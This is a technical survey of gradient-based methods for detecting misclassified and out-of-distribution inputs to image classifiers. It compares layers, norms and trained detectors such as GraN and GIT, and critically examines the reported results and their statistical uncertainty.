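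For transformers, whether the formula is more efficient than forming the gradient depends on the number of tokens, $T$. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) counts $2T^2(p+d)$ operations per input for the formula and $2Tpd$ for forming the gradient, in a layer with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the formula saves time below 384 tokens and memory below about 540. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) also notes that forming the full gradient becomes more efficient once the input is long enough.

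The L1 norm has no such formula, because these tables don't determine the absolute values of the summed entries. Computing it exactly for a convolutional or transformer layer therefore requires each input's full gradient. Rochette, Manoel and Tramel (2019), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute such gradients from each layer's inputs and output derivatives. This takes about as much arithmetic as ordinary backpropagation, but memory must hold a separate layer gradient for each input. For GPT-2's word-embedding layer, the gradients for ten inputs take about 1.5 GB. Processing one layer at a time avoids storing these gradients for the whole network at once.

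A whole-network norm must also include the normalisation layers' parameters. For LayerNorm, which is common in transformers, *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) obtains each example's gradient by multiplying two matrices entry by entry.

### Time and memory

In a typical layer, the forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes two of about the same size, one to pass the error signal down and one to form the weight gradient. Computing a whole-network score therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes, or closer to two if the product formula replaces the weight gradients. The activations of every layer must also stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

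The choice of pseudo-label can greatly increase the computation required. Using the predicted class or the uniform target takes one backward pass, but computing the expected norm takes one for every class, or 1,000 on ImageNet.

A last-layer score requires almost no computation beyond the forward pass, whichever of these labels it uses. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the last-layer gradient has about two million entries, but its L1 norm can be computed from just 3,048 numbers.

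Bu and colleagues measured memory use for ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training took 3.30 GB. Computing every image's gradient norm with whichever method needed less memory in each layer took 3.31 GB, and forming each image's gradients one layer at a time took 6.32 GB. Opacus, a library that stores the gradients of all layers for every image, ran out of memory on a 16 GB GPU. The methods' running times are less relevant here because private training needs a second backward pass that a detector can skip.

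Using only some of the layers is a workable compromise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) computes each example's gradient for 2.95 million parameters in the last four blocks of a small vision transformer. Scoring 5,000 images took 6.8 seconds on one RTX 4090 GPU, or 1.4 milliseconds per image.

PyTorch-OOD provides a ready-made implementation for the last layer, called *GradNormKL*. Its code example puts a CIFAR-10 classifier in evaluation mode, turns off gradients for every layer except the last, and feeds images to the detector in batches of 64. The score is the negated L1 norm of the gradient for a uniform target, so a high value means OOD. The research literature calls this method GradNorm, but PyTorch-OOD uses "GradNorm" for a different detector that needs labelled OOD data and an additional classifier.

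### Which layers work best

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* compares GradNorm at different depths of a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The OOD images come from four datasets of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Gradients from | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
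| Last layer | 86.31% | 54.70% |
| Block 4 | 85.11% | 65.07% |
| Block 3 | 78.11% | 71.73% |
| Block 2 | 76.63% | 74.34% |
| Block 1 (earliest) | 76.41% | 73.52% |
| All parameters | 81.14% | 69.35% |

Using all parameters gives worse results than using only block 4 or only the last layer. The L1 norm of the whole gradient is the sum of the layers' norms, so a layer with large gradients and little useful signal can dominate the sum. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* concludes that the last layer will always do best, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from a comparison on one network with one pseudo-label.

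Igoe and colleagues compared the whole network with the last layer on their small networks, using six pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Excluding the score that is zero by construction, using the whole network instead of the last layer changed the mean AUROC by −2.5 to +1.1 points. GradNorm's mean fell by 1.4 points and the expected norm's rose by 0.1. These changes are small compared with the standard deviations across dataset pairs, which ranged from 3 to 15 points.

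These results fit poorly with Lee and AlRegib's argument that an unfamiliar image produces a larger gradient because the network has to learn new features for it. Igoe and colleagues call this the *feature-extraction hypothesis* and object that fitting a label to one input doesn't require the network to learn anything general. The network only has to change its output for that input, and its outputs for other inputs can change in any way.

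They designed a score called BatchGrad to give the hypothesis a fairer test. It adds one training example from each class to the loss, so that fitting the whole batch requires a network that works for familiar inputs as well as the new one:

$$\sum_k p_k \,\big\|\nabla \log p_k(x) + G\big\|_1, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \nabla \log p_{y_i}(x_i) .$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example of class $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. If unfamiliar inputs require new features, the whole network's gradients should detect them better than the last layer's. But the last layer's gradients did better, with a mean AUROC of 92.5% compared with 78.7% for the whole network, so Igoe and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

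The test is not decisive, because $G$ contains no information about the test input. When the training examples are fixed, $G$ adds the same vector to every test gradient, which can hide differences between inputs. For example, if a parameter's gradient is 1 for a familiar input and 3 for an unfamiliar one, adding −2 gives both a size of 1. Without $G$, BatchGrad is the expected norm, which had an AUROC of 92.6% for the whole network and 92.5% for the last layer. The drop to 78.7% therefore comes from adding $G$, not from including the earlier layers. The whole-network result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points over the six dataset pairs.

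A gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. Even if training examples are added to the loss, the gradient doesn't measure how far the parameters would have to move to fit them all.

The ImageNet comparison can't settle the question either. GradNorm works worse in the early layers, but that is what would happen if unfamiliar images produced larger gradients there, because GradNorm scores inputs with larger gradients as more familiar. The evidence against using one norm for the whole network is stronger than the evidence against the hypothesis.

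Earlier layers can be useful when a method uses more than the gradient's size. Li, Fan and colleagues search for wrong training labels that a network has already memorised. They compute the gradient of the loss with the given label, divide its absolute values by their sum, and compare the resulting pattern with the average pattern of each class. On CIFAR-10 images with many wrong human labels, this method detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 96.5%, compared with 74.8% for the norm of the same gradients. Averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels, the AUROC was 95.8% with the last four blocks and 65.4% with the last layer alone. The paper is preliminary and studies labelled training examples, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

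### Which norm works best

An $L_p$ norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power $p$, adds them up, and takes the $p$-th root. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to large entries, and $L_\infty$ is simply the largest absolute value. The same ImageNet study tried ten values of $p$ on the last layer, including these:

| Norm | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| $L_{0.3}$ | 56.54% |
| $L_{0.8}$ | 55.80% |
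| $L_1$ | 54.70% |
| $L_2$ | 76.83% |
| $L_4$ | 82.03% |
| $L_\infty$ | 83.56% |

The paper states that L1 beats L2 by up to 22.31 points of FPR95, but its detailed results show an average gap of 22.13 points and a largest gap of 29.61, on the SUN scene images. It attributes the gap to L1 using all entries equally, while higher norms put too much weight on the largest ones. For example, the feature vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L2 norm, but the second has twice the L1 norm, so L1 can distinguish an image that activates many features moderately from one that activates a few strongly.

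Igoe and colleagues found that the choice of norm for the features $h$ matters even when the score uses no gradient. They multiplied a norm of $h$ by the energy score, $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$. On the same ImageNet benchmark, the mean AUROC was 87.9% with the L1 norm and 91.7% with $L_{0.3}$, although they acknowledge that they searched for the best norm on the test data.

The advantage of L1 depends on the data and the score. On the texture images, $L_{0.8}$ had an FPR95 of 33.40% and L1 had 61.42%, but on the plants and animals L1 was better by 16 points. In Igoe and colleagues' small experiments, the last-layer expected norm had a mean AUROC of 92.5% with L1 and 91.9% with the squared L2 norm. When they weighted all labels equally in averaging the norms, squared L2 was better, at 88.7% against 85.0%. The L1 score then reduces to the feature norm, while the squared L2 score keeps some information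 about the prediction.

Other summaries take little extra computation once the gradient is available, and a trained detector can use several of them per layer. The *minimum* and *maximum* are often close to quantities already in the output. If the label is the predicted class and no features are negative, the smallest entry of the last-layer gradient is $-(1-p_{\hat y})$ times the largest feature, and the largest entry is the second-highest probability times the same feature. *Skewness* measures how lopsided the distribution of entries is. Doubling the whole gradient doesn't change it, so it can add information that a norm lacks. The *mean* is useless for the last layer because $p - t$ sums to zero, which makes the mean always zero.

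| Choice | Sensible default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network mode | Evaluation | Other inputs in the batch don't affect the score |
| Batch loss | Sum of the individual losses | A mean makes scores depend on batch size |
| Layer for a single OOD score | Last | It needs no backward pass and had the lowest FPR95 on ImageNet |
| Layers for a trained detector | Several, with separate numbers for each | Large layers can't drown out the others |
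| Norm for the last layer | L1 | Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 22 points lower than L2's |
| Norm for layers with shared weights | L2 if memory is short | L1 requires each input's full gradient |
| Pseudo-label for the whole network | Predicted class or uniform target | The expected norm needs a backward pass for every class |

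## Training a small classifier to find misclassified inputs

A single gradient norm can serve as a score, but using norms from different layers requires combining them into one. The usual way to do this is to train a second, much smaller classifier while keeping the network fixed. This classifier takes the norms as input and outputs the probability that the network's prediction is wrong.

### The recipe

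1. Hold out labelled inputs that the network never saw in training. Use one part to train the detector and keep the rest for testing it.
2. Run each input through the network and note the predicted class.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with the predicted class as the label, and reduce each layer's gradient to a few numbers, such as its L1 norm, L2 norm and largest entry.
4. Add the confidence and entropy, which the forward pass already provides.
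5. Compare the prediction with the true label, and mark it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
6. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts this mark from the numbers.
7. On the test part, compare the detector's AUROC with that of confidence and of entropy.

Only the fifth step and the last step use the true label, so the finished detector can score an unlabelled input. The detector has to be trained on inputs that are new to the network, because networks often fit their own training examples almost perfectly. Predictions on those examples would include very few errors, and the correct ones would look more confident than correct predictions on new inputs.

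Logistic regression gives each summary $s_j$ a coefficient $b_j$, adds everything up and applies the sigmoid function:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma\Big(b_0 + \sum_j b_j s_j\Big) .$$

Training the classifier on only one summary can't improve the AUROC, because the sigmoid leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Training helps only if the summaries rank inputs differently from one another.

Many of the summaries nearly duplicate one another. When the mean of a layer's gradient is close to zero, for example, its standard deviation is approximately its L2 norm times a constant. Two such summaries can get large coefficients of opposite sign, whose effects cancel on the training data but not on new inputs. Regularisation prevents this by penalising large coefficients. *LASSO* penalises their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Ridge* penalises their squares, which shrinks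 them all, and the *elastic net* combines both penalties. Rescaling the summaries to the same spread first keeps the penalty from depending on their units.

Taking the logarithm of each norm also helps. With a feature norm of 3, the last-layer L1 norm is 3.6 at 40% confidence, 0.06 at 99% and 0.0006 at 99.99%. Without the logarithm, a linear model would score the last two almost identically, although one prediction may be far riskier than the other.

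### How many errors are enough

The detector learns from the network's mistakes, and an accurate network makes few. Collecting 1,000 errors takes 10,000 labelled inputs if the network is 90% accurate, and 200,000 if it is 99.5% accurate.

A common rule of thumb for logistic regression without a penalty is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. Seven summaries for each of four layers, plus entropy, make 29 features, so the detector would need about 300 errors to train on. With a penalty, it can be trained on fewer.

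Testing needs errors too. Correct predictions usually far outnumber errors, so the AUROC is close to an average over the errors: for each one, take the share of correct predictions that look less suspicious. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so for an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n$ errors, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

At an AUROC of 90%, this uncertainty is 3 points with 100 errors and just under 1 point with 1,000. Comparing two detectors on the same inputs is usually more precise, because they tend to do poorly on the same ones. Even so, a half-point difference on a test set with 100 errors is weak evidence that one detector is better.

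Cross-validation makes better use of scarce errors. It divides the held-out data into, say, ten parts and trains ten detectors, each tested on the part left out of its training. Some researchers also discard correct predictions until they are only as common as errors. This doesn't bias the AUROC, but it inflates the predicted probabilities of error. For example, if the real error rate is 1% and a detector trained on balanced data predicts a 50% chance that an input is misclassified, the actual chance is 1%.

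### Digits, letters and noise

Oberdiek and colleagues tested the approach in 2018 on EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits and over 400,000 handwritten letters. They trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 digits, kept 20,000 for training the detector, and tested on the other 200,000. Even a network with 99% accuracy would make 2,000 errors on a test set of that size. The network had three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a final layer with ten outputs. They repeated the random split ten times, training a new network each time, and averaged the results.

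Oberdiek and colleagues summarised the gradient by its L1 norm, L2 norm, minimum, maximum, mean, skewness and *kurtosis*, which measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme entries. The mean, skewness and kurtosis were no use as scores on their own. The regressions in the table combine the summaries of every layer with entropy, but not with confidence. They were trained only on digits, so the training data contained no letters, photographs or noise. The photographs are CIFAR-10 images, shrunk and converted to grey. The table's values are AUROCs for separating correctly classified digits from the inputs named at the top.

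| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | Photographs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 97.82% | 87.62% | 99.13% | 92.95% |
| Entropy | 97.74% | 88.44% | 99.42% | 93.52% |
| L2 norm | 97.78% | 87.27% | 98.34% | 91.05% |
| Maximum | 97.70% | 86.92% | 98.34% | 87.05% |
| Regression, no penalty | 94.76% | 85.94% | 80.26% | 89.41% |
| LASSO | 97.75% | 89.34% | 99.23% | 93.86% |
| Ridge | 97.59% | 88.63% | 98.93% | 94.08% |
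| Elastic net | 97.79% | 89.27% | 98.82% | 93.47% |

For misclassified digits, the gradients add nothing. Confidence, entropy and the single summaries all lie within 0.12 points of each other, and no regression beats confidence. This is expected from the last-layer formula for the predicted class. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* cites a later survey that also found gradient-based uncertainty strongly correlated with entropy.

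The penalty makes a large difference. Without it, the regression scores 3 points lower than entropy alone on misclassified digits and 19 points lower on photographs, even though entropy is one of its inputs. Its coefficients fit the digits in the validation set but work poorly on anything else.

On letters, LASSO beats both baselines, confidence by 1.7 points and entropy by only 0.9. The standard errors across networks are about 0.2 points, so the lead over entropy is probably real. On photographs, LASSO does slightly worse than entropy, and on noise its lead of 0.3 points is well within the standard errors.

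The choice of baseline matters even more for AUPR. With photographs as the target, LASSO gains 14.1 points over confidence and 5.1 over entropy. Oberdiek and colleagues emphasise the gain over confidence, but the detector takes entropy as an input, so it must outperform entropy alone to show that its gradient features help.

### Adding a few unfamiliar inputs

Oberdiek and colleagues also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units as the detector. It could use gradients from early layers, which had not helped the regressions. But when trained on digits alone, it was worse than confidence at finding misclassified digits and very poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

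They then added *outlier examples*, which are OOD inputs marked as wrong, to the detector's training set. They started with 200 images of uniform noise, then added 200 photographs, then 200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets. They also tested the detector on two kinds of input that were not in its training set, letters in printed fonts from the notMNIST dataset and Gaussian noise. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten digit networks, with five detectors for each.

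| Test inputs | Confidence | Entropy | Detector, digits only | With uniform noise | With all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 97.84% | 97.74% | 94.59% | 96.51% | 96.68% |
| Omniglot | 97.84% | 98.05% | 94.38% | 97.29% | 97.84% |
| notMNIST | 95.24% | 95.41% | 85.90% | 93.22% | 94.86% |
| Photographs | 99.03% | 99.24% | 81.19% | 96.27% | 99.09% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.49% | 94.36% | 56.09% | 98.37% | 98.17% |
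| Uniform noise | 93.87% | 94.31% | 86.77% | 94.22% | 94.42% |
| All OOD inputs | 95.83% | 96.04% | 80.55% | 95.49% | 96.64% |

A few hundred examples improve detection substantially. Uniform noise alone, which is easy to generate, raises the overall AUROC by 15 points. It even helps with misclassified digits, perhaps because the detector then relies less on patterns that hold only for the validation set.

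The detector trained with all three kinds of outlier example beats the baselines only slightly, scoring 0.81 points higher overall than confidence and 0.60 higher than entropy. Nearly all of this lead comes from Gaussian noise, where it scores 3.8 points higher than entropy. On the other four sets it averages 0.2 points lower than entropy, and it is one point worse at finding misclassified digits. Because Gaussian noise closely resembles the uniform noise in the training set, the experiment gives little evidence about how the detector handles new kinds of unfamiliar input. On notMNIST, the only other kind missing from the training set, it scores 0.55 points lower than entropy.

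The detector was also trained on outlier examples, while entropy and confidence used none, which gives it an advantage unrelated to gradients. A fairer control would be to train the same small network on the softmax probabilities, with the same 600 images.

### Blurring the input

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) computes the gradient on a slightly blurred copy of the image instead of the original. It first runs the original image through the network to get the predicted class $\hat y$. It then runs the blurred copy through, computes the loss with $\hat y$ as the label, and takes the L1 norm of each layer's gradient. A logistic regression turns these norms into a probability that the prediction is wrong. For the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the logistic regression has just 35 parameters.

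The purpose of the blur is to remove whatever misled the network. Let $\tilde p$ and $\tilde h$ be the probabilities and features for the blurred copy. The last-layer norm is then

$$2\,(1-\tilde p_{\hat y})\,\|\tilde h\|_1 ,$$

so it depends on how much probability the *original* prediction keeps after the blur. Suppose the network labels a grainy photograph of a cat "dog" with 99% confidence, and the blurred copy gives "dog" only 40%. The output factor is 0.02 for the original and 1.2 for the copy. Blurring can therefore expose a confident mistake that the ordinary predicted-class gradient would miss, provided that the mistake depends on fine detail.

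Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID, which compares an input's activations with those of 100 training images. They tested both methods on natural errors, noisy images and *adversarial examples*, which are images with small changes designed to cause an error. They trained a separate detector for each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for natural errors only.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | GraN | LID | Errors in the test set |
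|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.89% | 93.25% | 97.35% | about 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.47% | 89.30% | 87.25% | about 250 |
| SVHN | 90.29% | 91.86% | 83.49% | about 500 |

The last column follows from the networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 87.47% leaves 1,253 errors among 10,000 test images. Lust and Condurache added an equal number of correctly classified images and tested on a fifth of the total, about 500 images, half of them misclassified. The standard error is then up to 2 points, about as large as GraN's lead over LID. The 8-point lead on SVHN is much more convincing.

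GraN also takes less computing time than LID (0.5% as much on CIFAR-10), although LID would have been faster if it had stored the activations of the 100 training images. LID also has to store those images, about 307,000 numbers.

The comparison leaves out confidence, the standard baseline, so it can't show whether GraN improves on it. Results on other networks suggest that it might not. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 97% from confidence alone, 4 points above GraN. This is only weak evidence, because a less accurate network may make errors that are harder to detect. Adding confidence to the comparison would have taken almost no extra work.

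### Learning from artificial errors

An accurate network makes few mistakes to train a detector on, but one can cause more by altering its inputs. Lust and Condurache (2023), in *GIT*, trained detectors on images altered by the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They set the amount so that the network misclassified half of the altered images. They used the other half as the examples of correct classification, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by recognising that an image had been altered.

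GIT also extends GraN by using four altered copies of the input instead of one. Besides the Gaussian blur, it applies a median filter, which removes isolated bad pixels, and a Wiener filter, which reduces noise and blur from the camera. The fourth copy comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Each copy has its own logistic regression on the layer norms, and a final logistic regression combines their outputs.

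The next table gives AUROCs for GIT on a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, another attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

| Tested on | Trained on natural errors | Trained on FGSM | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 87.74% | 87.22% | 87.27% |
| Errors from Gaussian noise | 61.30% | 96.22% | 96.98% |
| Errors from FGSM | 52.73% | 97.50% | 96.89% |
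| Errors from DeepFool | 17.02% | 91.82% | 91.59% |
| SVHN images (OOD) | 46.67% | 73.87% | 81.32% |

A detector trained on artificial errors found natural errors almost as well as one trained on natural errors. But the detector trained on natural errors was barely better than chance on noisy images and much worse than chance on DeepFool images. Its AUROC of 17% on DeepFool means that it usually ranked the errors as safer than the correct predictions.

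The test set was probably too small to detect a real difference of half a point on natural errors. For this network, the reported rates of correctly rejected inputs are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests that the test set had only 97 images of one kind. The standard error would then be up to 3.3 points. The failures on altered images are far too large to be explained by sampling error. A detector trained only on clean images is risky if the camera may become noisy or the lighting may change.

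When trained on FGSM images, GIT had a higher AUROC for natural errors than GraN in seven of eight comparisons across two networks and four datasets. It led by 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10, and on the other datasets the differences ranged from −2.2 to +2.4 points. On the DenseNet, the AUROC rose from 79.2% with only the Gaussian blur to 83.7% with the autoencoder added, 86.3% with the median filter, and 87.2% with all four.

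Gradients may contribute little to these gains. When Lust and Condurache restricted GIT to the last layer, its AUROC for natural errors on the DenseNet was 87.28%, compared with 87.22% for all layers. The restriction also made little difference for noisy and adversarial images, and AUROC clearly fell only for SVHN images, by 4 points. The last-layer norm depends only on $\tilde p_{\hat y}$ and the size of the features, so GIT may mostly detect changes in the prediction when the image is filtered. A logistic regression on the four values of $\tilde p_{\hat y}$ would test this.

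The comparison again omits confidence. On CIFAR-100, GIT reached 81.3% and 79.6% on its two networks, while confidence reached 84.9% on the network that Zhu and colleagues tested. The networks differ, and GIT had no natural errors to train on, but these results give no reason to expect GIT to outperform confidence.

### Objects in photographs

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a class and a score. One image can produce a hundred candidate boxes, most of them wrong, so there are enough errors to train a more flexible classifier on more features.

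If one box serves as the pseudo-label for the whole image, the loss penalizes every other box, including correct ones around other objects. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* therefore compares the chosen box only with overlapping candidates of the same class. It also computes separate gradients for the parts of the loss for the box's location, score and class. For the YOLOv3 detector, this gives six gradients from the last layers. Taking the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, L1 norm and L2 norm of each gives 36 numbers per box.

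The classifier that judges the boxes is an ensemble of 30 small decision trees, trained by a method called gradient boosting. (The name has nothing to do with parameter gradients.) The study used ten-fold cross-validation and compared three sets of features:

- The gradient summaries.
- Output features from *MetaDetect* (2020), such as the score, the class probabilities, the size of the box and the number of overlapping candidates.
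- Features from Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time and measures how much the output varies, here over 30 runs.

The table shows how well each separates true boxes from false ones in three standard image collections. VOC and COCO contain everyday scenes, and KITTI contains street scenes.

| Features | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, without a trained classifier | 89.8% | 83.8% | 96.5% |
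| Gradients | 94.6% | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| Output | 94.4% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| Dropout | 95.3% | 89.6% | 97.6% |
| Output and gradients | 95.2% | 88.6% | 98.5% |
| Output and dropout | 96.1% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| All three | 96.5% | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Gradients improve on the score by 1.5 to 4.8 points, but output features do nearly as well or slightly better. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training a classifier on many features, whatever their source. Adding gradients to the output features gains 0.3 to 1.5 points, and adding them to the output and dropout features combined gains 0.2 to 0.7. These gains are small, but they exceed the variation between cross-validation runs, so the gradients contain some information that the other features lack.

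A small gain in AUROC can mean far fewer errors at a particular threshold. For pedestrians in KITTI, the score alone produced about 1,200 false boxes when the threshold allowed 50 missed pedestrians. The gradient classifier and the dropout classifier each cut this to between 600 and 700, and combining all three sets of features cut it to about 450. However, the score alone made the fewest total errors when false boxes and missed pedestrians counted equally.

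Computing the gradients takes many operations, about as many as dropout. In the study, the gradients also had to be computed one box at a time, whereas the dropout runs can go in parallel.

Lust and Condurache also applied GIT to object detection on KITTI, with a different detector. They replaced each box's score with the trained classifier's estimate and measured mean average precision, which is higher when true boxes rank above false ones. The original score and output features from a blurred copy of the image both gave 0.43. Gradients from the original image gave 0.48, gradients from the blurred copy gave 0.52, and an ensemble of ten networks gave 0.49. On images with added Gaussian noise, gradients from the original image gave 0.14, gradients from the blurred copy gave 0.24, and the ensemble gave 0.17. Gradients therefore improved on blurring alone, unlike in the CIFAR-10 results, where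 the last layer was enough.

### Pixels and regions in street scenes

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Maag and Riedlinger used last-layer gradients to look for errors that two versions of the same segmentation network made on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes.

For single pixels, they removed the most uncertain pixels first and compared the remaining error with the error under a perfect ordering, where a smaller gap is better. The L2 norm did slightly better than confidence on one network, with a gap of 0.0268 compared with 0.0277, and slightly worse on the other, with 0.0365 compared with 0.0327.

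Maag and Riedlinger trained a linear classifier to recognise regions that don't overlap any real object of the predicted class. They averaged several gradient norms over each region, with separate values for its interior and its edge. Their baseline was MetaSeg, a similar set of features built from the softmax output and the region's shape. Adding the gradient features raised MetaSeg's AUROC by at most 1.02 points, to a best value of 93.31%.

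Maag and Riedlinger take this as evidence that the gradients contain information absent from the softmax output. But according to the last-layer formula, the gradients add only the feature norm. Adding that norm directly to MetaSeg would be an equally simple test.

Their method at least adds little running time. Computing all the norms increased the time per image from 3.02 to 3.05 seconds on the larger network, while Monte Carlo dropout with 25 runs took 7.52 seconds.

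### Recent work on medical images

A learned module can now replace gradient summaries for finding misclassified images. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) attaches a small network to a layer of the trained classifier without changing the classifier. One branch of the network estimates how noisy the input is. The other is trained to alter the layer's features as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, and the change that remains in the output is used to measure how unfamiliar the input is to the classifier.

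Xu and Fan tested the module on retinal photographs, for glaucoma detection, and on photographs of skin lesions. On the retinal images, the noise estimate detected errors with an AUROC of 87.0%, compared with 76.9% for the other branch and 82.9% for the strongest competing method. On the skin lesions, the noise estimate reached 76.9%, the other branch 85.5%, and the strongest competing method 84.6%. Since the better branch depends on the dataset, a user would need labelled errors to choose between them, or could feed both into a logistic regression.

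The retinal test set has 770 images, and the classifier gets 90.9% of them right, which leaves about 70 misclassified. With so few misclassified images, the standard error of the AUROC is up to 4 points, far more than the 0.2 points of variation that Xu and Fan report across repeated runs. Repeating the training shows how stable the method is on those 770 images, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the small sample.

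Xu and Fan describe gradient norms as an effective earlier approach, but their comparison includes neither a gradient norm nor plain confidence. Their results therefore don't show whether the module finds more errors than a threshold on the classifier's own output would.

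## Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A detector trained only on a classifier's mistakes can respond to unfamiliar inputs in arbitrary ways, which is why a few hundred outlier examples helped so much in Oberdiek and colleagues' experiment. Lee and AlRegib trained a detector directly to distinguish ID from OOD gradients. Its AUROCs were close to 100% on most pairs of datasets, but the OOD test images came from the same datasets as the outlier examples used in training.

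### The method

Lee and AlRegib first train a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the ID dataset. For each new image, they compute the binary cross-entropy loss with a label of all ones and run one backward pass. They take the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each *parameter set*, such as the weights or the biases of one layer. A standard ResNet-18 has 62 of these sets, so each image yields 62 numbers. A small network with two fully connected layers uses these numbers to predict whether the image is ID or OOD.

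The detector's training labels record only which dataset an image came from. A misclassified in-distribution image is labeled familiar, so the detector doesn't learn to find errors.

Igoe and colleagues incorrectly describe Lee and AlRegib's loss as having a uniform softmax target. A detector built from that description would receive GradNorm's gradients instead. The seven gradient scores they tested all use softmax probabilities, and none uses a trained detector, so their experiments don't test Lee and AlRegib's method.

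### Does an unfamiliar image need new features?

Lee and AlRegib expect larger gradients for unfamiliar images because the network must learn new features for them, not just connect existing features to the new label.

But a network can fit an all-ones label without learning any features. Raising the ten biases of the last layer raises all ten logits for every input. If every logit is −3, adding 8 to each bias raises every sigmoid output from about 5% to over 99%. The same ten changes work for familiar and unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images may still have larger gradients, but lower logits or larger activations could be the cause.

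Lee and AlRegib trained a network on MNIST digits and measured larger gradients for CIFAR-10, SVHN and two other sets of colour photographs than for MNIST. The loss values overlapped much more across datasets than the gradients did, so the gradients contained information that the loss lacked. However, the photographs are also brighter than MNIST images, which are mostly black. The gradient in the first layer depends on the error signal multiplied by the pixel values, so a brighter image can have a larger gradient whether or not it is familiar.

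Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) illustrate the argument in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. A network trained on the digits 0 and 6 learns curves but no straight lines, so it can only approximate a 1. A network that also trains on 7s learns straight lines and can represent the 1 properly. The 1 is OOD for both networks, since neither has a class for it, but by this reasoning its gradient should be small in the second network. If the argument is right, gradients reveal features the network hasn't learned, so they won't flag a new class made of familiar ones.

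The trained detector's results can't confirm or refute the argument that unfamiliar images have larger gradients, because the detector learns whatever difference separates the two datasets and would do just as well if unfamiliar images had smaller gradients.

### Results on unfamiliar images

Lee and AlRegib compared their detector with confidence, ODIN and the *Mahalanobis* method. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. Its full version also alters the image slightly and combines several layers. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of many kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes. The table gives AUROCs.

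| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Confidence | ODIN | Full Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30% | 94.93% | 97.10% | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 93.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79% | 94.48% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50% | 81.49% | 95.05% | 99.79% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 83.69% | 83.82% | 99.23% | 99.77% |
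| SVHN | LSUN | 82.85% | 82.98% | 99.54% | 99.93% |

The gradient detector did worst on TinyImageNet with the CIFAR-10 network, where it trailed the full Mahalanobis method by 6.5 points. TinyImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 more than the other OOD sets do, so this result fits the idea that gradients reveal missing features. Lee and colleagues report 96.92% for this pair in a 2022 paper with the same design, but they don't explain why the result changed. The other five ResNet results are the same in both papers.

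They also suggest that the method works especially well when the OOD images are more complex than the training images, as when a network trained on house numbers is given photographs. The table gives little support for this, because the CIFAR-10 network separated SVHN just as well as the SVHN network separated CIFAR-10.

The size of the detector's lead depends on the baseline. The 2022 paper adds the energy score as a baseline, which uses only the logits and had AUROCs of 97.7% to 98.9% on the ResNet trained on SVHN. On that network, the detector beat confidence by 16 to 18 points but energy by only one to two points. On a DenseNet trained on SVHN, energy did worse than confidence, and the detector beat confidence by 5 to 8 points.

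### Corrupted images

Lee and AlRegib also trained detectors to separate clean images from corrupted ones. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions at five levels of severity, and CURE-TSR, a similar collection of traffic sign images.

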